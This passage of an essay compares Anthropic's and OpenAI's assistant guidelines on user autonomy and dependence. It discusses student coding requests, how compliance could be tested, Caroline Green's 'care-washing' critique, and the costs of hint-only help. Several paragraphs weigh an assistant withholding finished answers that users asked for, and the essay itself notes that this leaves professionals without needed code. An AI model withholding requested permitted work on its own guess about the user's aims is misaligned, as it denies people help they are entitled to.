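Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidelines for their assistants' behavior have different starting points. One test in Anthropic's constitution is whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as a tool, with the aim of giving users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible and letting them adapt the tool to their own purposes.

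If a student pastes in a coding exercise and asks for the solution, giving it to her seems right under the 2025 wording, because she has decided how to use the tool. Under Anthropic's standard, the assistant should also consider whether she is trying to learn. If she had said she wanted only hints, both would favor withholding the solution, because respecting her autonomy would then require it.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision emphasizes people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which brings the documents closer together. It also contains a tension that the older wording mostly avoided. When a student chooses to be given the answer to an exercise, the assistant can't fully respect her choice and also have her do the exercise herself, so somebody has to decide which aim comes first.

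A written rule helps only to the extent that the model follows it. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution. Askell and colleagues promise to be open about such gaps, including in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI has been collecting difficult prompts, written partly by models and reviewed by experts, to test how well its models follow each principle in the Model Spec.

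*HumanAgencyBench*, the most relevant outside study, found that assistants often gave the answer to simulated users who had asked only for guidance. Those assistants came out before the current rules, so their scores are a baseline and don't show how well the rules work. The rules also keep changing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update revised the guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The larger reorganisation followed two months later.

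Testing compliance is difficult when a rule depends on what the user wants. If a student asks for an essay and the assistant writes it, a grader can't tell from the essay whether the assistant broke the rule. A fairer test would use pairs of conversations with the same request but different reasons. For example, a user might ask for code in both, but say in one that she is preparing for an exam and in the other that she needs the code for a report by five o'clock. An assistant that follows either document should respond differently in the two conversations. If it gives the same finished code in both, the rule has had no visible effect.

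### Caroline Green's objection

Caroline Green, who directs research at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, doubts that the companies' language deserves so much trust. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, she notes that Anthropic writes of genuine care and of users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity, and that OpenAI has recommended the care economy as a source of work for people who lose their jobs. She warns of "care-washing", the use of caring words to disguise self-interested conduct, and includes "dependency engineering" in her list of risks.

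She also objects that people may come to expect less of care if they accept that software can provide it, since real care depends on presence, trust and small acts of recognition. She adds that governments may use AI as an excuse to give fewer resources to human carers, who are mostly women and already undervalued. She wants care communities to help set minimum standards that companies can be held to.

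Anthropic had already conceded part of the first point in January, when it admitted that its model may fall short of the constitution. That is only a partial answer, because a company can admit to imperfection and still profit from dependence. Green's argument shows that the companies' choice of words is poor evidence of how much they care, but not that their conduct is uncaring. This is a good reason to test the assistants.

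Her picture of human care is also a little too favorable. The aides who dressed residents every morning were present, and many were surely fond of them, yet they often took over tasks residents could do themselves. A relationship can make overprotective help feel better without making it less harmful. Her case on standards is strong, though, because nursing-home residents and their carers know things about unwanted help that a software company could easily miss.

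Her worry about personal data also applies to fading help, because an assistant has to keep a record of what each person can't do in order to decide when to step back. A student might accept a tutor keeping such a record but object strongly if an employer could see it.

### The price of holding back

Help that leaves some of the work to the user takes longer, at least at first. The result may also be worse, as it was for people with a high need for cognition who used Buçinca and colleagues' learning version. A few more mistakes hardly matter on a pupil's practice sheet, but a nurse calculating a dose should get the right number straight away and practise another day.

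Lower approval is probably the drawback developers fear most, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. Shoppers rated the assistant trained on hindsight about as highly as the other assistant, even before they knew the outcome. Most programmers preferred the assistant that suggested less. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, people with a low need for cognition trusted the learning version more than the system that always recommended an answer, and those who learned more tended to enjoy the task more.

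However, none of these people had asked for a finished answer and received a hint instead. The shoppers wanted accurate information, and the programmers were glad to stop getting long suggestions they hadn't requested. A student who has asked twice for the solution is likely to be less forgiving and can easily switch to a competitor's assistant. If only one company withheld solutions, it might lose the students it was trying to protect.

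The largest drawback of giving learners hints instead of finished work could be wrong guesses about who wants to learn, because most people who ask for finished work may just want it. Suppose 20 of every 100 coding requests come from learners. A fairly good detector flags 16 of them, but it also wrongly flags a fifth of the other 80, which is another 16. Half of the hints would then go to people who needed working code. Better detection would reduce these errors, but learners and professionals often type the same words.

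Asking people whether they want to learn inconveniences them less. With the same detector, the assistant would ask 32 people one short question and could remember their answers, so each would lose a few seconds once. It would still miss four learners, and some of the other learners would say they didn't want to learn and regret it before the exam.
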